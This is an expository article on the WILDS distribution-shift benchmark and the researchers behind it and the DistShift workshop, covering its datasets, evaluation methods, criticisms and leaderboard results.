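# The DistShift workshop organizers and the Stanford WILDS benchmark group

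## The people, the project and the problem of distribution shift

DistShift was a workshop on distribution shifts held in 2021, 2022 and 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets, with fixed rules for training and scoring, that researchers use to measure how well a model performs when its test data differ from its training data. A team led from Stanford University first released it in December 2020. Shiori Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh, then doctoral students at Stanford, and their adviser Percy Liang built the benchmark with twenty co-authors and also helped organize the workshop. Their fellow organizers included Fanny Yang of ETH Zurich and Hongseok Namkoong of Columbia University, who were not WILDS co-authors.

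### A tumor classifier in a new hospital

Most work in machine learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. As Stanford AI Lab describes the usual practice, researchers collect data, split them at random, train on one part and test on the other. Because the split is random, the test data contain nothing systematically new, but the data a model is given in real use may.

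Suppose a classifier predicts whether a small patch in a microscope image of lymph node tissue contains tumor. Its developers train it on slides from a few hospitals and then install it in another. The laboratory there may stain tissue a little differently and use a different scanner, and the patients may differ too. The task is the same, but the images have changed, and a model that relies on the colors in its training slides will make mistakes.

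Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this case in *WILDS*, using patches from five hospitals. After standard training, their model correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% of patches from a hospital outside that data. Half of the patches contained tumor, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The 70.3% is a rough figure because accuracy on the outside hospital varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Earlier research on similar slides had pointed to staining as the main difference between hospitals.

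This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. A domain is a labeled source of data within a dataset. Here each hospital is a domain; in other WILDS datasets a domain can be a camera, a country or the writer of a product review. The model's score without the shift, 93.2%, is its in-distribution (ID) performance, and its score under the shift, 70.3%, is its out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. The 22.9-point difference is the ID-OOD gap.

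"Standard training" also has a technical name, empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given $n$ training examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, ERM looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Nothing in the formula refers to domains, so every patch counts equally whichever hospital it comes from, and a hospital that supplied few patches has little influence on the result.

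### Data as a mixture of domains

Koh and colleagues put the problem in a compact notation. Every data point is a triple $(x, y, d)$ of an input, a correct answer and a domain. Each domain $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$, and both the training data and the test data are mixtures of these distributions:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

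The weights $q_d$ are the domains' shares of each mixture, and they add up to one. In this notation, a shift is a change in the weights. For the tumor classifier, the new hospital has weight zero in training and weight one in the test. The learning algorithm receives the domain labels during training. Depending on the application, the model may also receive them at test time.

Two kinds of shift follow from the notation, and most research in the field deals with one or the other. In domain generalization, the training and test mixtures share no domains, so the model must do well on hospitals or cameras that were absent from training. Researchers usually score the model by its average performance over the test data. In subpopulation shift, every test domain was present in training and only the proportions change. Researchers usually score the model by its performance on the domain where it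 does worst, because a good average doesn't help users in a small group that the model serves badly.

CivilComments, one of the WILDS datasets, is used to train and test models that detect toxic comments on online news articles. A model trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 92.2%. Koh and colleagues also measured its accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mentioned each of eight demographic identities. On the worst of these groups, its accuracy was only 56.0%. According to the Stanford AI Lab, a typical failure is to flag a harmless comment as toxic because it mentions Black people.

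Some datasets combine the two kinds of shift. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, the model trains on images from before 2013 and is tested on images from 2016 or later. The same world regions appear in training and testing, but there are far fewer training images from Africa than from the Americas. The model's score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst.

### Training for the worst-served group

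If the worst group is what counts, an obvious remedy is to train for it directly. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does this by replacing ERM's average with a maximum over groups $g$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The inner part is the average loss within one group. The maximum selects the group on which the current model has the highest average loss, and training then adjusts the model to reduce that loss.

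For example, suppose 900 training examples come from group A and 100 from group B, the loss is the error rate, and there are two models to choose from.

| | Error on A | Error on B | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 60% | 10.5% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 12% | 20% | 12.8% | 20% |

ERM selects model 1, which has a respectable average accuracy of 89.5% but fails on most of group B. Group DRO selects model 2, which is 2.3 points less accurate on average but makes two thirds fewer errors on group B. In use, model 1 makes fewer errors overall if group B makes up less than about 15% of cases. If the two groups are equally common, model 1 is wrong 32.5% of the time and model 2 is wrong 16% of the time.

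In the mixture notation, the loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low loss however the proportions change. But a new hospital is generally not a mixture of the old ones, so a low loss on each training hospital guarantees nothing about it. Koh and colleagues still tried group DRO on the hospital data, where it concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss. They credit the method to Hu and colleagues in 2018 and Sagawa and colleagues in 2020, and trace its idea to a 2015 statistical approach by Meinshausen and Bühlmann.

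### How the five organizers came to the subject

Distributionally robust optimization is also the thread that ties several of the organizers together before WILDS existed. Namkoong worked on it as a doctoral student at Stanford, where John Duchi and Peter Glynn advised him. The earliest conference paper in the curriculum vitae of Namkoong (2025) is one with Duchi, from 2016, on a version of the problem without named groups. There the training procedure considers all distributions $Q$ that lie within a set distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$ and guards against the worst of them:

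$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, D_f(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The distance $D_f$ is an f-divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This version matters because group labels are often missing. Hashimoto, a Stanford colleague of Liang's, writes on his research page that training to minimize average loss tends to favor the majority group however much data there is, and that the direct solution, training for the worst-off group, requires knowing who belongs to which group.

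In 2018 Hashimoto, Megha Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang took up that problem in a paper on fairness without demographic labels, which was a runner-up for the best paper award at ICML, another of the main machine learning conferences. They studied systems that retrain repeatedly on data from their own users, so a group the model serves badly may shrink over time. The WILDS notation holds each $P_d$ fixed whatever the model does, and Koh and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as an example of the feedback loops outside the benchmark's scope.

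After finishing his doctorate in 2019, Namkoong spent a year as a research scientist at Facebook, then moved to Columbia in 2020. In 2026 he was an assistant professor in the Decision, Risk, and Operations division of Columbia Business School, working on AI systems for decision-making.

Sagawa came to the subject in the same way. She had studied computer science and molecular and cell biology at Berkeley and worked at D. E. Shaw Research before starting her doctorate with Liang. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa, Hashimoto and Liang, 2019) was her first paper on robustness with him. It deals with language models that train on a broad mix of topics, such as news, reviews and fiction, but that a user may apply to a single narrow one, such as restaurant reviews. A University of Oxford speaker biography from the fourth year of her doctorate describes her work as developing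 methods based on distributionally robust optimization and analyzing how they behave in deep learning.

According to the summary of a later talk at Princeton University, Sagawa divided her research into subpopulation shifts and shifts to new domains, with WILDS in the second group. She had found that existing methods did well on the artificial shifts in earlier benchmarks but failed on the real ones in WILDS, and she then developed her own method for new domains. By August 2026, Sagawa was a research scientist at OpenAI.

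Koh first worked on making models interpretable and reliable, "especially in biomedical applications," according to Facebook Research's *Pang Wei Koh* (2018), a profile from his third year as Liang's doctoral student. A few years later, the emphasis had moved to changing data. Innovators Under 35 honored him for work on reliable machine learning, and its profile, *Pang Wei KOH* (2022), describes the problem as models that fail unexpectedly on noisy data or data from a new distribution. It also notes his close collaboration with practitioners and domain experts. That collaboration suited WILDS, whose datasets came from ecologists, pathologists and crop scientists. He has since become an assistant professor at the University of Washington and a visiting research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, according to *Pang Wei Koh*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, which made him a fellow in 2024.

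Liang was the common adviser and is the last author of the WILDS paper. He took his doctorate at Berkeley in 2011 and has worked on a wide range of problems in machine learning and language. Stanford University, in *Percy Liang*, places robustness among his past topics and puts his present focus on foundation models, large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. In 2026 Liang gave his post as associate professor of computer science and director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and invited prospective collaborators to join Marin, a community that develops such models in the open. (The heading of Stanford's profile has "Professor" and its text "Associate Professor.")

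Yang had worked on a different kind of shift. She co-authored a 2019 paper with Kamyar Azizzadenesheli, Anqi Liu and Anima Anandkumar on label shift, in which the frequencies of the classes change but the examples within each class look the same as before. For example, if a hospital starts receiving sicker patients, tumors become more common but look the same. *WILDS* cites that paper. Yang's later publications stay close to the subject. Her page in the bibliography ML Anthology, *Yang, Fanny*, lists papers from 2023 and 2024 on classification when classes or groups are unevenly represented and on finding small groups in data full of outliers. She is a professor at ETH Zurich, and her team works on trustworthy machine learning, according to the university's job advertisement *Postdoctoral Researcher in Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Park, a postdoctoral researcher who works with her, says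 she is in the university's Statistical Machine Learning group.

Sagawa, Koh and Namkoong each had a working tie to Liang before the first version of WILDS came out, two as his students and one as a co-author. Namkoong was also at Stanford until 2019 and overlapped there with Liang and Koh. Sagawa, Koh and Liang worked together more in 2021. Besides WILDS, they co-wrote at least three papers that year, according to the computer science bibliography dblp and the Stanford AI Lab's references. In one, they found that letting a model abstain when it is unsure can widen the disparities between groups. In another, they proposed a way to improve results for the worst-performing group without using group labels in training. In the third, they reported a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. These ties qualify the claim that DistShift grew out of WILDS. The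 benchmark may well have prompted the workshop, but some of the organizers already had working ties before WILDS came out.

### Dates, institutions and funding

The team posted the first WILDS paper on the preprint server arXiv in December 2020 and presented it at a NeurIPS workshop for retrospectives and surveys. That version, *Wilds* by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, offered seven datasets: satellite images for land use and for poverty, camera-trap photos of animals, tissue slides, molecules, product reviews and online comments. The team had worked with experts from each field to pick datasets with realistic shifts that measurably hurt standard models. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), published at ICML in July 2021, brought the total to ten by adding microscope images of genetically altered cells, photos of wheat fields and Python source code. Version 2.0 added unlabeled data in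 December 2021, and its paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022.

The author list grew along with the data, from sixteen names to twenty-three. Three of the seven newcomers, from INRAE (the French national institute for agricultural research), the University of Saskatchewan and the University of Tokyo, had helped create the original wheat dataset. Two more came from Recursion, a drug discovery company that works with the kind of cell imaging used in another of the new datasets. The other institutions besides Stanford were Berkeley, Cornell, Caltech and Microsoft Research. The collaboration can fairly be called Stanford-led, since thirteen of the twenty-three authors had Stanford addresses and the two who shared first place, Koh and Sagawa, were both Liang's students.

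Koh and colleagues name as their main sources of money US National Science Foundation award 1805310 and an Open Philanthropy Project award, for which they give no number or title. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, has been called Coefficient Giving since November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Koh and colleagues also thank the US defense research agency DARPA, the Army Research Office and ten companies, including Amazon and NVIDIA. Several of the authors held personal fellowships.

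One Open Philanthropy grant matches by recipient and date. In May 2017, in *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years (July 2017 to July 2021) for research on AI safety and alignment by Liang and three graduate students. The aims were to train younger researchers, make technical progress and establish AI safety as a field. Liang planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the agenda and to begin with some of four topics: robustness to adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model), verification of machine learning systems, models that detect when their predictions are uncertain, and using natural language to specify goals. He thought general principles from this work were reasonably likely to bear on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though that would be much harder to check than progress on the topics themselves.

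The four topics do not include distribution shift, although the first and third are closely related to it. Little can be inferred from this, because Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising and chose to leave his directions fairly open. It later recommended a further $1.5 million over three years for his research, again on AI safety and alignment.

The Open Philanthropy money behind WILDS therefore probably came with a stated AI safety purpose, but the benchmark did not necessarily share that purpose. Koh and colleagues motivate WILDS by the failures of ordinary systems in hospitals, nature reserves and online forums, and say they hope for models that people can deploy reliably there.

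## Choosing the datasets and measuring the cost of a shift

WILDS builds on data that specialists had already collected for their own purposes. The team decided which datasets to keep, how to split the data into training and test sets, and how to score a model. Each of those decisions affects how much a shift appears to reduce a model's performance.

Koh and colleagues set three conditions for a dataset. Standard models had to do substantially worse under the shift than without it. The split and the score had to reflect a realistic use of the model, which the team judged with experts in the field. The dataset also had to offer "potential leverage," meaning training data from several labeled domains. For example, a training algorithm needs slides from more than one hospital to distinguish a shade of purple that marks a tumor from one that comes from a single laboratory's stain. The number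 of training domains ranges from three hospitals in the tumor data to 44,930 groups of similar molecules in the chemistry data.

The team judged realism, which has no numerical measure, by asking separately whether the data, the task and its metric, and the split between training and test data were plausible. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it only at night, for example, would use real photos but an unrealistic split, because anyone building such a system would include night photos in the training data. A task can also be partly realistic. Ecologists often want to know how many individual animals of each species live in an area, and naming the species in each photo is a simpler task that still helps them.

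### Real and synthetic shifts

Many benchmarks of the time created their shifts artificially, for example by adding noise to photos or by training on cartoons and testing on photographs. The well-known Colored MNIST recolors handwritten digits so that color predicts the right answer in some domains and the wrong one in others. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses a version with two domains where color correlates with the answer (+90% and +80%) and a third where the correlation is reversed (−90%). Existing methods scored well in the first two domains but poorly in the third.

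Success on a synthetic benchmark may not carry over to data from hospitals or satellites. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on real satellite images. They therefore present WILDS as a complement to synthetic benchmarks, which they still consider important for controlled experiments.

Synthetic shifts let researchers change one thing at a time. In the Colored MNIST experiments, adding a training domain with the usual color relationship left accuracy on the worst domain far below the typical level. Adding one with the reversed relationship (−80%) greatly narrowed the gap. Researchers can't adjust a real hospital this way, but they can add an artificial pattern to real data. *CIV-DG* (2026) selected slides from the WILDS tumor data so that an invented grouping variable correlated with the hospital, and left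 the tumor labels unchanged. This tested whether a method ignored the hospital's artifacts and still found the disease.

### The ten datasets

The table gives the ERM scores that Koh and colleagues reported. Higher is better in every row, but the metrics differ, so scores can't be compared across rows. "New" stands for domain generalization, "groups" for subpopulation shift and "both" for a combination.

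| Dataset | Task | Domain | Shift | Metric | ID | OOD | ID comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photo | Camera | New | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Train-to-train |
| Camelyon17 | Find tumor in tissue | Hospital | New | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | Train-to-train |
| RxRx1 | Identify a genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | New | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 | Mixed-to-test |
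| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's biological activity | Molecular scaffold | New | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 | Random split |
| GlobalWheat | Locate wheat heads | Photo session | New | Average session accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 | Mixed-to-test |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Identity mentioned | Groups | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | Average |
| FMoW | Classify land use | Year and region | Both | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 | Mixed-to-test |
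| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from space | Country, urban or rural | Both | Lower of urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 | Mixed-to-test |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | Both | 10th-percentile reviewer accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 | Average |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | Code repository | Both | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 | Train-to-train |

A scaffold is a cluster of molecules with a similar structure. Average precision measures how well a model ranks positives ahead of negatives, which matters in the chemistry data because only 1.4% of the labels are positive. Macro F1 is the average of per-species scores that penalize both missed animals and false alarms, so a rare antelope species counts as much as a common turkey species.

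These metrics reflect what the models' users care about. Conservationists care most about rare species, and programmers mainly want help with class and method names. But the metrics also make some of the drops look larger than plain accuracy would. On iWildCam, macro F1 falls by 16.0 points, while plain accuracy falls by only 4.1, from 75.7% to 71.6%. On Py150, accuracy on class and method names falls by 7.5 points, while accuracy over all tokens falls by 4.9. The table therefore shows the drop in the cases users care about, which can be much larger than the drop on a typical example.

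### Separating the shift from the difficulty

A model may score lower on new data because it failed to adapt or because the new data is harder. For example, wheat heads that grow close together are hard to tell apart, even for a model trained on that field.

Write $S(A \to B)$ for the score of a model that trains on distribution $A$ and takes its test on distribution $B$. The usual ID-OOD gap then splits into two parts:

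$$
\begin{aligned}
S(\text{train}\to\text{train}) - S(\text{train}\to\text{test})
&= \underbrace{S(\text{train}\to\text{train}) - S(\text{test}\to\text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} \\
&\quad + \underbrace{S(\text{test}\to\text{test}) - S(\text{train}\to\text{test})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the drop in performance caused by the shift matters here, and measuring it requires $S(\text{test}\to\text{test})$, the performance of a model trained and tested on the test distribution. A fair comparison would need as many labeled examples from the test distribution as the training set contains. None of the ten datasets has that many, so the team used substitutes.

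In a mixed-to-test comparison, the team replaces some training examples with examples from the test distribution, keeps the total about the same, and trains a new model on the mix. It scores both this model and the original on the remaining test data, so the difficulty of that data doesn't bias the comparison. Because the new model has to fit both distributions, it may score lower than a model trained only on the test distribution, and the comparison may then understate how much the shift lowers performance. A good score also confirms that one model can handle both distributions.

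A train-to-train comparison is easier to run because it scores only one model, on the test data and on held-out data from its training domains. However, the result also reflects any difference in difficulty between the two sets of data. The team accepted this for iWildCam and Py150 because it had randomly assigned many cameras and code repositories to training and test, so neither set should be harder overall.

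The uncontrolled train-to-train comparison can overstate or understate the effect of a shift. On FMoW, the satellite image dataset, it gives a gap of 26.0 points, while the mixed-to-test comparison gives 16.3. On RxRx1, the cell image dataset, it gives 6.0 points and mixed-to-test gives 9.9, mainly because the held-out training data contained more of a cell type on which the model is less accurate.

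### Wheat fields and lymph nodes

GlobalWheat models train on photos from Europe and are tested on photos from North America and Australia. The ERM model scored 77.1% on new photos from the European sessions and 51.2% on the full test set. For the mixed-to-test comparison, Koh and colleagues moved half of the test photos into the training set, where they made up about a quarter of the images. On the other half, the original model scored 49.6% and the model trained on the mixed set scored 63.3%.

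Training the model on photos from the test sessions closes about half of the 27.5-point gap between 77.1% and 49.6%. That half, 13.7 points, is the estimated effect of the shift. The other 13.8 points arise mostly because the test photos are harder, although some may come from fitting all the regions at once. The effect of the shift varied widely between sessions. It was 31.0 points in one session at Maricopa in the United States and 1.2 in Saskatoon, Canada.

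For Camelyon17, the official 22.9-point gap comes from a train-to-train comparison, so it may include a difference in difficulty. The team ran a partial check by moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into training. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. These are averages over ten runs that varied a great deal, but the 11.9-point improvement is about three times its standard error. The single slide added less than 2% to the training data, so the shift probably lowers accuracy by more than 11.9 points.

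The drop is real, but its size, 22.9 points, also depends on the choice of test hospital and on how the team chose training settings. The team picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. On a different outside hospital, which the team used for choosing settings, the same models scored 84.9%, only 8.3 points below their ID score. When the team instead chose settings by ID performance, the model reached 98.7% in the training hospitals and 65.8% in the test hospital, a gap of 32.9 points.

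For CivilComments and Amazon, the ID score is the average over everyone, which controls for even less. Annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention certain identities, and some reviewers may write text that reveals little about their rating. Koh and colleagues calculated that even if the model were equally accurate for every Amazon reviewer, accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile would be 65.4% by chance alone, which accounts for 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap in the table.

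### What the team rejected

The Stanford AI Lab says it left out the data on driving, policing and computational biology because either performance did not drop much or the disparities had causes other than the shift.

The policing data recorded New York's stop-and-frisk searches, in which officers stopped pedestrians on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The model had to predict who had one. At a threshold that found 60% of all weapons, about 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged were armed, against 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. To test whether a subpopulation shift explained this gap, the team trained a second model on the same number of examples, all of them Black pedestrians. Its precision for them was slightly worse, at 13.1%. A similar test for the Bronx, the borough with the lowest precision, also showed no improvement. Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops,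 so they were not a minority in the data. Koh and colleagues concluded that the records were noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing, and that a method for handling shifts would not help. They also said they oppose stop-and-frisk, with or without machine learning.

BDD100K is a collection of driving photos. The model had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or traffic lights, appeared in each photo. Its accuracy rose from 87.1% on a mix of daytime and other photos to 89.7% on photos taken outside daytime. A model trained on New York photos was one point less accurate on California photos. Earlier studies had found clear drops in performance on the same photos when models had to outline objects or draw boxes around them, and the team suspected that its task was too easy to reveal the problem.

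The biology data showed a substantial drop in performance but still did not qualify for the benchmark. The task was to predict where two proteins, MAX and JUND, attach to DNA in different types of cell. For JUND, average precision was 54.1 on the cell types in training and 42.9 on new ones. But models trained only on the cell type they were tested on reached 62.4. A single model apparently could not fit several cell types even without a shift, so a better method for handling shifts was unlikely to solve the problem. Training was also unstable, and the cell types differed greatly in difficulty.

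Some rejected shifts came from data that WILDS does use. When the team split Amazon reviews by year instead of by reviewer, performance dropped by at most 1.1 points.

### The effect of selecting for large drops

The benchmark included only datasets with a large drop in performance, so the drops in all ten don't show how often models fail in new settings. The rejected cases show that some realistic shifts do little harm, but they aren't a random sample either, so counting them still wouldn't give a failure rate. Selection may also exaggerate the size of the drops, since a dataset was more likely to be included if chance inflated its measured drop.

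Selecting datasets with a performance gap matters less for the benchmark's main purpose, because a dataset without a gap can't be used to test whether a new method closes one. The selection becomes a problem when people cite WILDS as evidence that machine learning models generally fail in the real world.

### Criticism of the data and their construction

Some of the simplifications in WILDS conflict with its aim of realism. The best entrants in a 2019 competition on the original RxRx1 data identified the genetic treatments in new batches almost perfectly, whereas the WILDS baseline is 29.9% accurate. Koh and colleagues explain that they kept three of the six color channels, shrank the images and used a lighter network. The competitors had also used the fixed layout of the experiments and the known labels of control samples. The WILDS team rules out such techniques because they do not make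 a model generalize better. The rule is reasonable for comparing training methods, but a laboratory knows the layout of its own plates and would presumably use it.

Other complaints concern details of the images. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) crops away a frame, apparently on the camera-trap photos, because it reveals which domain an image comes from. A model could use such a frame to link a species to a particular camera, and the link would be useless at a new camera. But real camera traps may well produce such frames, so removing them makes the test cleaner and possibly less realistic.

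Results on several datasets also depend on few or very small test domains. *ODP-Bench* (2025) notes that WILDS datasets have one fixed division into training and test data, while other benchmarks test on each domain in turn. PovertyMap is an exception, with five divisions. A fixed division makes results from different papers comparable, but it means the Camelyon17 test result depends on one hospital, and Koh and colleagues warn developers against tuning their methods to it. Because some iWildCam test cameras supplied only a handful of photos, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) calls accuracy at the worst camera "extremely brittle" and instead averages over cameras with at least 50 photos. The official macro F1 avoids this problem because it averages over species.

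CivilComments is split at random, so *Suitability Filter* (2025) treats it as having no separate OOD data, even though the dataset fits the WILDS definition of subpopulation shift.

Researchers still choose WILDS for its realism. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds a new test from iWildCam and FMoW because their shifts occur naturally and both datasets include matching in-distribution test data.

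A dataset can also stop meeting the conditions as models improve. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025), ERM scored 31.3 on iWildCam, almost the same as the original 31.0. Both results came from the same type of pretrained network, so this is closer to a replication than to proof that newer models still struggle. On Camelyon17, where the original baseline was trained from scratch, the pretrained network reached 88.7%. ERM did better still in *HypCBC* (2026), scoring 94.0% in the test hospital, so its drop from the training hospitals could be at most 6 points. It scored 91.2% in the validation hospital, so the test hospital, which the team had picked because it looked most different, was no longer the harder of the two.

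## Comparing methods on the WILDS leaderboard

After assembling the datasets, the WILDS team opened a public leaderboard that ranks training methods by their scores on the test sets. On its website, the team credits the Open Graph Benchmark, an earlier collection of datasets for machine learning on graphs, with inspiring the design of WILDS.

### The rules and the reasons for them

The WILDS software package downloads each dataset, splits it into fixed training, validation and test sets, and calculates the official metrics. This prevents researchers from choosing an easier test hospital or computing macro F1 slightly differently, so differences in score should come from the methods.

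Koh and colleagues also asked developers to use the default network for each dataset and no outside data. Otherwise a high score might come from a larger network or extra data. They still wanted people to try new architectures and additional pretraining, so they planned a separate leaderboard for those entries.

A developer also has to choose settings, such as how fast the model learns and when training stops. For Camelyon17, the model trains on slides from three hospitals, the developer compares settings on a fourth, which is the OOD validation set, and only the final model is tested on the fifth. Like the test slides, the validation slides come from a laboratory unfamiliar to the model, so settings that work well on them should have a better chance of working at the fifth hospital. Comparing settings on the test hospital itself would tune the method to that one hospital.

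Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. On their test suite, DomainBed, choosing settings by ID performance gave better OOD results than using OOD validation. Koh and colleagues found the reverse or no difference on WILDS. They suggest the number of domains may matter, since DomainBed has few and some are as different as cartoons and photos.

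Training also involves chance, because a network starts from random values and sees its examples in random order. The WILDS team ran each baseline at least three times and reported the average and standard deviation, and its package includes a script that combines predictions from several runs. The team encourages developers to test on every dataset that suits their method, but it would also consider a large improvement on one type of shift a substantial advance. A single ERM run on all ten datasets takes about 67 hours on an NVIDIA V100 processor, by the package's estimates.

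At least one later benchmark, MillionTrees, copied this arrangement. It tests models on finding trees in aerial images and follows the WILDS format, according to MillionTrees' *Submissions*. All entries, standard or non-standard, must include three runs and may not use the test set for training or model selection. Standard entries also may not use extra data, and their developers may not add the validation set to the training data after choosing their settings. Their models also may not recalculate certain internal averages on the test images, because that would adapt them to the new domain. Some of these details may be MillionTrees' own additions.

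### The first comparison

The team compared ERM with three methods that use domain labels. One was group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing group. The other two, CORAL and IRM, add a penalty to ERM's average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

The penalty $\Omega$ measures how differently the model treats the training domains, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's last-layer features, which should make the features of slides from different hospitals statistically similar. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features that would need a different final classifier in each domain, which should favor signs of tumor that mean the same thing in every hospital.

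The table gives OOD scores in each dataset's official metric.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
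| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM has the best score on eight of the ten datasets. CORAL is slightly ahead on iWildCam. The only large improvement is on CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, still 22 points below ERM's average accuracy. CivilComments is the only pure subpopulation shift in the benchmark, and group DRO was designed for that problem. CORAL and IRM also did well on CivilComments, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their code, which trained the model on more examples from the smaller groups.

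The result agreed with what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found a few months earlier, when they compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and carefully implemented ERM matched the state of the art. Koh and colleagues were still optimistic, because CORAL's inventors had built it for a different problem, in which the developer has unlabeled data from the new domain, and because future methods might exploit the fact that WILDS has many more training domains than earlier benchmarks. By July 2021, the method Fish, which encourages training updates from different domains to point in the same direction, ranked first on several datasets, according to Stanford AI Lab.

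### Adding unlabeled data

Version 2.0 of WILDS, from December 2021, tested unlabeled data as another possible remedy. Labels are expensive, but camera traps and hospital scanners produce unlabeled images all the time. The team added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight datasets, leaving out RxRx1 and Py150. In six of the eight, some of these examples come from the test domains, so a model can train on slides from the new hospital without their diagnoses. WILDS kept the labeled data and the metrics unchanged, so older scores are directly comparable.

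The accompanying paper, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tests three families of methods. Domain-invariance methods, such as CORAL, train the model to represent labeled and unlabeled domains similarly. In self-training, the model predicts the missing labels and then trains on those predictions. In self-supervised pretraining, the model first trains on a task that needs no labels, such as recognizing that two altered images came from the same original, and then trains on labeled data.

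Many of these methods did no better than standard training on the labeled data alone, although some had worked on artificial shifts such as from photos to sketches. The only clear gains were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. The successful methods there relied heavily on data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. This probably suits tissue slides, because a random change of color resembles a change of stain. An equivalent for molecules is harder to see, because a small alteration may change the property the model has to predict.

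### Larger pretrained models

The big improvements came from larger or differently pretrained models, which the main leaderboard's rules exclude. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, an unofficial collection of scores from papers, lists 41.4 for ERM with a large vision transformer, against 31.0 for the original ERM baseline, which used the same training objective with a smaller network. That is a gain of about 10 points, compared with 1.8 for CORAL, the best of the special methods in the first comparison. The highest score on the list is 46.0, from a 2022 method called FLYP. It fine-tunes CLIP, an OpenAI model pretrained on images and their captions from the web, with the same image-and-text objective used in pretraining.

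More recent papers report somewhat higher scores. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that VDPG, an existing CLIP-based method, scores 46.5 on iWildCam, 46.4 on FMoW and 96.0 on Camelyon17. The paper's new method, L2C, scores 48.6 on iWildCam and 46.7 on FMoW. The original ERM model scored 32.3 on FMoW. Its in-distribution score on iWildCam was 47.0, so L2C does better on unfamiliar cameras than ERM did on familiar ones. But both VDPG and L2C adapt to each test domain using a few of its images, which is easier than the original WILDS task.

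The size of the network again matters more than the method. VDPG also has a much lower pair of scores, 30.1 on iWildCam and 37.8 on FMoW, apparently from a smaller version of CLIP. The larger network therefore adds about 16 points on iWildCam, while L2C improves on VDPG by 5.1 points with the small network and 2.1 with the large one.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares several fine-tuning methods on the same mid-sized CLIP network, which is a fairer test of the methods themselves. Its own method, SAE-FT, has the highest OOD score on iWildCam, but on FMoW it only equals a simple baseline with an L2 penalty.

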